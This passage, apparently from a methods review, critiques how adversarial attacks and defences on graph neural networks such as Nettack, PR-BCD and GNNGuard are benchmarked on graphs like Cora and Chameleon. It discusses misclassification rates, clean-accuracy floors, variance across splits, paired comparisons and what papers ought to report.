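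A model can't memorise the clean graph in a poisoning test because it never receives that graph, so poisoning tests can help to check whether memory explains a good evasion result. GRAND, for example, trains on the unlabelled nodes by making its predictions for them agree across random versions of the graph. In the transductive benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, its average misclassification rate on Cora with one link was 16.3% in evasion tests and 20.8% in poisoning tests. This increase of 4.5 points was the largest for any of the nine defences on Cora. However, the undefended GCN's average rate after poisoning was about 29%, so memory of the clean graph probably explains only a small part of GRAND's robustness.

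This flaw may affect comparisons between attacks less than it affects claims about defences, because an ordinary GCN has no such mechanism for memorising the graph. *EvA* (2025) introduces an attack based on evolutionary search. Its main experiments are inductive, and it adds transductive results on Cora-ML for completeness. It reports that the new attack beats earlier ones in both settings.

### Attack rankings on other graphs

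Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are sparse citation graphs in which linked papers usually share a class. The Wikipedia graphs Chameleon and Squirrel are denser, and their linked pages often belong to different classes. The table gives evasion rates from the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues for attacks with a budget of one link against a GCN.

| Attack | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |
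| Nettack | 29.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

Nettack, one of the strongest attacks on Cora, almost never succeeds on the Wikipedia graphs. Its rank among the seven attacks, averaged over the undefended victims and all budgets, worsens from 1.6 on the citation graphs to 5.5 on the Wikipedia graphs. L1D-RND improves from 6.3 to 2.3, but its results vary widely, and its rate on Squirrel in the table has a standard deviation of 33 points.

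These results also complicate the finding that well-connected nodes are safe. Ngo and colleagues suggest that attacks may do worse on real networks, where nodes have more links than in Cora. But pages in Squirrel average more than 40 links, and FGA and PR-BCD each flipped most of the targets with a single change. This may be because neighbours from many classes leave the GCN with thin margins, so even a small change in a large neighbourhood can decide the prediction. The Wikipedia graphs differ from the citation graphs in both density and class mixing, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of the two.

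On the much larger citation graph OGB-arXiv, SGA was more effective than PR-BCD at every budget against both victim models. With one link, SGA made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets in the evasion test, compared with 23.3% for PR-BCD, whereas on Cora PR-BCD was ahead by six points. L1D-RND also beat PR-BCD against GraphSAGE at four of the five budgets. The OGB-arXiv ranking comes from a single split and doesn't include Nettack, which was too slow.

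## Metrics, uncertainty and what a paper must report

Readers cannot tell from a single split how much of a ranking is due to luck, or from a misclassification rate alone whether the victim model was accurate before the attack. Authors usually have the numbers that would answer both questions, but many papers omit them.

### Three measures of damage

Let $C$ be a model's clean accuracy and $M$ its misclassification rate. Suppose the attacker goes through all the test nodes one at a time and no wrong prediction turns into a right one. Then

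$$\text{accuracy after the attack}=C(1-M),\qquad \text{accuracy lost}=CM.$$

The next table applies this to three models. The clean accuracies in the first and last rows come from Shchur and colleagues' measurements on Cora, and the other inputs are invented.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Misclassification rate | Accuracy lost | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 58.2% | 0% | 0 points | 58.2% |
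| Weak GNN | 70.0% | 15% | 10.5 points | 59.5% |
| GCN | 81.5% | 20% | 16.3 points | 65.2% |

The GCN looks worst by misclassification rate and by accuracy lost, yet it still has the highest accuracy under attack. An operator choosing a model would care mainly about accuracy under attack, shown in the last column. But a defence can score well on that measure merely because it classifies the clean graph better.

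An attacker may also target only a share $q$ of the nodes, in which case overall accuracy is about $C(1-qM)$. If a paper reports only $M$, readers cannot calculate any of these figures.

### Classifiers that ignore the links

A network that uses only each paper's words can't lose accuracy when an attacker changes links, so its accuracy is a floor for judging defences. The table shows the misclassification rate at which a GCN would be no more accurate than this network. The accuracies are averages over the 100 random splits used by Shchur and colleagues.

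| Dataset | GCN | Words only | Rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 58.2% | 28.6% |
| CiteSeer | 71.9% | 59.1% | 17.8% |
| PubMed | 77.8% | 70.0% | 10.0% |

On CiteSeer, plain logistic regression on the words did slightly better than the network, at 61.0%, which lowers the last figure to 15.2%.

The floor matters most on PubMed, where the links add little. In the evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues, GOttack flipped a GCN's predictions for 62% of targets on Cora and 60% on PubMed, with a budget of five links per target. If those rates held for all nodes, the GCN would remain more accurate than the words-only network until the attacker targeted about 46% of the papers on Cora, or about 17% on PubMed. These are rough estimates, since the two studies used different splits and the benchmark's targets aren't a random sample.

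Attacks on features have a similar floor. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the links and doesn't use the words, so changing the words can't lower its accuracy. It reached 74.4% on Cora, only 7.1 points below the GCN.

GNNGuard became a words-only classifier of this kind on Chameleon, where it removed every link and had a misclassification rate of zero over 52,500 trials, covering all attacks and budgets in both evasion and poisoning tests. Ngo and colleagues call the defence fragile on such graphs, but their results tables don't show clean accuracy next to the zeros. Readers need that figure to tell whether the words alone classify Chameleon well, which would make removing the links a sensible choice, or whether the perfect score belongs to a poor model.

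The zeros also distort the ranking of the attacks. All seven tie on Chameleon, but the published average ranks for GNNGuard, which combine Chameleon with Squirrel, run from 1.0 for L1D-RND to 6.5 for GOttack. These ranks match the result of breaking every tie in the order of the table's rows. If tied attacks shared ranks equally, L1D-RND, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA would all have an average rank of 3.4.

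RUNG, the strongest defence on the two Wikipedia graphs by misclassification rate, is a less clear case. The benchmark's main text describes it as a strength that RUNG reduces the misclassification rate under most attacks to about 2%. An appendix describes the same low rates as a decline from the 18.63% RUNG had on citation graphs, and lists it among the defences that become unstable. Clean accuracy would show which interpretation is right.

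A zero can also come from a failed run. On PubMed, FGA and PGD have a rate of exactly 0.00% against the defence NoisyGNN at every budget, although L1D-RND flipped 31% of the targets with one link. Neither attack adapts to the victim, and FGA flipped 36% of a GCN's targets on the same graph with one link. Perhaps the two attacks returned an unaltered graph, or missing results were recorded as zeros. Either way, the zeros lower NoisyGNN's average one-link evasion rate on PubMed from about 22.5% to 16.05%.

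### Where the variation comes from

Even a correct score would change if the experimenter repeated the test with a different split, initial weights or targets. A figure after a "±" sign is hard to interpret unless the paper states which of these varied.

Results from Shchur and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the first two. On PubMed, the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points when both the split and the initial weights varied, and 0.5 on the standard split, where only the weights varied. Squaring these gives variances of 8.4 and 0.25, so the splits produced nearly all the variation. On Cora the deviations were 1.3 and 0.8, so the initial weights account for more than a third of the variance. The separation is approximate because the standard split has different numbers of validation and test nodes.

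Standard deviation is also a poor summary of skewed results, as they point out. GAT scored 85.7 ± 20.3% on the graph of Amazon photography products, a range that extends above 100%. Its median was close to those of the other models, but its 138 failed runs lowered the mean and widened the spread. Listing or plotting every run would clearly show these failures.

For an attack tested on $K$ splits, with $R$ training runs per split and $T$ targets per run, a simple model of the variance of the average rate is

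$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{KR}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{KRT}.$$

Here $\sigma_S$ is the spread between splits, $\sigma_R$ the spread between training runs on one split, and $\sigma_T$ the spread between targets in one run. Suppose they are 3, 2 and 45 points. $\sigma_T$ is large because each target scores either 0 or 100.

| Design | Splits | Runs per split | Targets per run | Standard error |
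|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 5 | 3 | 50 | 2.2 points |
| Twice the targets | 5 | 3 | 100 | 1.8 points |
| Twice the runs | 5 | 6 | 50 | 1.8 points |
| Twice the splits | 10 | 3 | 50 | 1.5 points |
| More splits, fewer runs | 15 | 1 | 50 | 1.9 points |

Adding splits reduces all three terms, whereas adding targets reduces only the last. The final row has the same number of trained victims and targets as the first, but its average is more precise because they are spread over more splits.

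### Is PR-BCD better than Nettack?

In the evasion test on Cora with one link, Ngo and colleagues found that PR-BCD flipped 32.13% of a GCN's targets (241 of 750 trials) and Nettack flipped 29.60% (222 of 750).

If the trials were independent, each rate would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{750}}\approx 1.7\text{ points},$$

where $p$ is the rate written as a fraction. The standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, so PR-BCD's lead of 2.5 points is about what chance alone could produce.

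The trials aren't independent, however. Results for all 150 targets on a split depend on the same training labels, and results for the 50 in one run also depend on the same trained weights. The ten best-connected targets are probably almost the same nodes in all three runs. This dependence makes the true uncertainty larger than the simple formula gives.

Choosing fixed groups of targets, by contrast, reduces the variation between runs. Suppose five equally sized groups have success rates of 2%, 3%, 30%, 30% and 95%, for an average of 32%. The outcome is nearly certain in three of the groups, so the overall rate would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, compared with 6.6 for 50 targets that each had a 32% chance. The reported standard deviations, 3.50 points for PR-BCD and 5.19 for Nettack, are also lower than the simple formula predicts.

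Those deviations give another estimate of the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points if the 15 runs are independent, and about 2.8 if the three runs on each split are so alike that only the five splits count. PR-BCD's lead is therefore between 0.9 and 1.6 standard errors, too small to establish that it is the better attack.

Readers could easily conclude the opposite from the benchmark's main results table, because it gives the GCN's misclassification rates in per cent but their deviations as fractions. It lists PR-BCD at 32.13 ± 0.04 and Nettack at 29.60 ± 0.05. If those deviations were in percentage points, PR-BCD's lead would be about 50 standard deviations. The same table gives GNNGuard's deviations in percentage points, and the appendix does so for both models.

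### Paired differences

These calculations treat the two attacks as separate experiments, but both ran on the same five splits. If a split produces a fragile victim model, both attacks score higher on it. Subtracting one rate from the other on each split removes that shared variation.

The table shows two invented sets of results, each giving the number of targets flipped out of 150 in every split. Both sets match the published totals. PR-BCD has the same five counts in both sets, but they fall in different splits.

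| Split | Nettack | PR-BCD, case 1 | Lead | PR-BCD, case 2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 43 | +5 | 54 | +16 |
| 2 | 42 | 46 | +4 | 47 | +5 |
| 3 | 44 | 47 | +3 | 51 | +7 |
| 4 | 47 | 51 | +4 | 43 | −4 |
| 5 | 51 | 54 | +3 | 46 | −5 |
| Total | 222 | 241 | +19 | 241 | +19 |

Let $\bar d$ be the mean of the five leads and $s_d$ their standard deviation, both in percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the true lead is

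$$\bar d\pm2.78\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt5},$$

where 2.78 is the value from the $t$ distribution for five observations. In case 1 the interval runs from 1.8 to 3.2 points, which is good evidence for PR-BCD. In case 2 it runs from −4.6 to 9.7, and the comparison is undecided. The usual table of means and standard deviations would be identical for both.

Five splits are still few. If two attacks were equally good, one of them would lead on all five splits about 6% of the time. Random splits of one graph also overlap, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

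If both attacks face the same trained victims and targets, their results can be compared node by node. Suppose only PR-BCD succeeded on 25 targets and only Nettack succeeded on 6. The difference of 19 would be hard to attribute to chance. If the numbers were 100 and 81, the difference would be the same but the evidence would be much weaker. A file with 750 rows, one per trial, would let any reader check this and reweight the target groups.

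Close results make ranks unreliable too. In the poisoning test for the same victim, graph and budget, Nettack flipped 251 targets, GOttack 250 and PR-BCD 246, so Nettack ranked first by one target and PR-BCD fell from first to third. A pattern across many tests is better evidence. With budgets of two to five links, Nettack was the best attack in 36 of 48 evasion tests on the citation graphs, which is unlikely to be chance even though the tests aren't fully independent.

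### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Better statistics don't make two papers' results comparable if the papers test different things. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this with *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB), which sets common rules and supplies datasets, code and public leaderboards.

In GRB, the attacker sees the graph and all the labels except those of the test nodes. The attacker does not see the model or its defence, but may query the model a limited number of times. Zheng and colleagues call this setting black-box, although it is close to what Ngo and colleagues call grey-box. The model trains inductively on trusted data, and attacks begin only after training.

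GRB has two scenarios. In graph modification, the attacker may change a limited share of the existing links. In graph injection, the attacker adds new nodes without changing the existing ones. GRB caps the number of new nodes, the number of links each may have, and how extreme their features may be. Injection is closer to what a spammer can do, since opening new accounts is easier than editing other people's.

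The injection scenario comes from a KDD Cup 2020 competition. That competition was transductive, so defenders could identify the injected nodes by memorising the genuine ones. GRB's inductive rule prevents this.

The first version covered seven ordinary models, twelve attacks and five defences. Two of the defences, adversarial training and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network), were general training methods. Zheng and colleagues found that either can make many models significantly more robust when used properly. A comparison of two architectures could therefore be misleading if only one of them included layer normalisation.

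GRB standardised the threat setting, the data and the software, and its designers promised to publish trained models and attacked graphs so others could reproduce the leaderboards. But according to Ngo and colleagues, it left out targeted attacks, poisoning and the distinction between graphs like Cora, whose linked nodes usually share a class, and graphs like Chameleon, whose linked nodes usually don't. Its official scenarios therefore can't be used to check most of the results that attack papers report on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

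A leaderboard also ranks finished methods without equalising the effort that went into tuning them, and it goes out of date. GRB's designers promised continuous updates, but a high position means little if nobody has entered a newer attack, so the date of the latest entries matters.

### Shared code and shared mistakes

Unlike GRB, DeepRobust doesn't prescribe a test. Both kinds of shared software remove one source of disagreement, because two groups that use the same version run the same implementation of Nettack. But the groups also share any error in that implementation. If ten papers rely on one faulty function, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than a single paper.

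Ngo and colleagues reused code from the DeepRobust and GreatX libraries and from repositories released by the defences' authors. They had to drop GCN-Jaccard from their experiments on the Wikipedia graphs because of an implementation error. Their appendix also describes that defence backwards, as removing links between nodes whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so a programmer who followed the description would delete the good links and keep the suspicious ones. Publishing the code lets readers find out which rule the experiment used.

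Defaults also spread less visibly, through example code. The usage example for GRB trains a GCN with Kipf and Welling's epoch limit, dropout rate and learning rate, then runs an injection attack for ten epochs. These settings are fine for a demonstration, but a researcher who copies them into an experiment may test a defence against an attack that ran for too few epochs to work.

Two simple controls catch many such errors. The first is to run the whole procedure with a budget of zero. This should give a misclassification rate of zero in an evasion test, and in a poisoning test it measures how many targets' predictions change through retraining alone. The second is to check that the misclassification rate changes with the budget. GNNGuard's rate on Squirrel was 35.73% for four of the attacks at every budget from one to five links, in both evasion and poisoning tests, so the number of changed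 links evidently had no effect.

### What to report

| Item | What to state | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph version | Source, numbers of nodes and links after processing, whether the graph is the largest connected component | Whether two papers that name Cora attacked the same graph |
| Splits | The node lists themselves, not only the proportions | Whether a result depends on a lucky division of the nodes |
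| Seeds | Seeds for initial weights, targets and attacks, and which of them varied | What the figure after "±" measures |
| Architecture | Layers, hidden size, normalisation, dropout and method of initialisation | Whether a difference comes from the named model or from an unnamed part of it |
| Search grid and effort | Every value tried, the number of trials per model and the selection rule | Whether one model won because it got more tuning |
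| Stopping rule | Monitored quantity, patience, epoch limit and which weights training returns | Which of several possible victims the attack faced |
| Retraining procedure | Whether poisoned victims reuse the seed and settings, and whether validation data are clean | Whether errors come from the changed links or from a different training run |
| Surrogate | Architecture, training, tuning, and any access to the victim | Whether a weak result reflects a poor search or a poor match |
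| Budget | The number of changes per target or for the whole graph, with each undirected link counted once | Whether "5%" means the same number of changes |
| Targets | Selection rule, number in each group and results by group | Whether an average reflects typical nodes or an unusual mix |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy before and after the attack, next to that of a network that ignores links | Whether a robust model is also a useful one |
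| Paired uncertainty | The difference on each split, with an interval in percentage points | Whether a lead is larger than chance would produce |
| Code | The exact version, with altered graphs and results for each target | What the experiment did where the text is vague or wrong |

The entry on initialisation is easy to overlook. Ngo and colleagues use each model's usual method, so the GCN starts from Glorot weights and GraphSAGE from Kaiming weights, which differ in scale. GraphSAGE's lead over the other undefended models could therefore come from its architecture or its starting weights.

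Papers also need to calculate percentage changes carefully. The benchmark's appendix reports that attack success on GRAND fell from 19.05% on citation graphs to 3.33% on the Wikipedia graphs, "a 471.40% relative decrease", but a rate cannot fall by more than 100%. The decrease is 15.7 percentage points, or about 83% of the original rate.

### A cheaper version

Most of these items cost nothing but space. The expensive part is training, and a group with one graphics card can still run a sound comparison of two attacks on one victim. For a GCN on Cora, one design would be:

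1. Draw 15 random splits and publish them.
2. On each split, train 20 randomly chosen configurations and keep the one with the best validation score. This takes 300 runs.
3. Train one final GCN, one surrogate and one words-only network per split, which takes 45 runs.
4. Choose 50 targets per split and run both attacks on the same targets with the same surrogate. This gives 750 evasion trials per attack and requires no further training.
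5. For poisoning, retrain the victim for only ten randomly chosen targets per split. With two attacks, this takes 300 runs.
6. Compute the difference between the attacks on each split, and publish the result for every target.

The total is 645 training runs, about 0.14% of the 453,461 in the large benchmark. Ngo and colleagues needed 0.7 to 1.6 seconds to train and set up a surrogate on Cora, so training should take roughly 15 minutes on similar hardware. Based on their timings, running Nettack and PR-BCD on the targets would take about 45 minutes more.

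The poisoning result would be less precise because it is based on 150 trials per attack. A group that also lacks the compute for the search could skip the 300 selection runs by reusing the splits and settings released with the benchmark, but it would then have to describe its result as a comparison at one configuration. It could test how much the result depends on that configuration by attacking two or three other settings with similar clean accuracy, each of which adds only 15 training runs.
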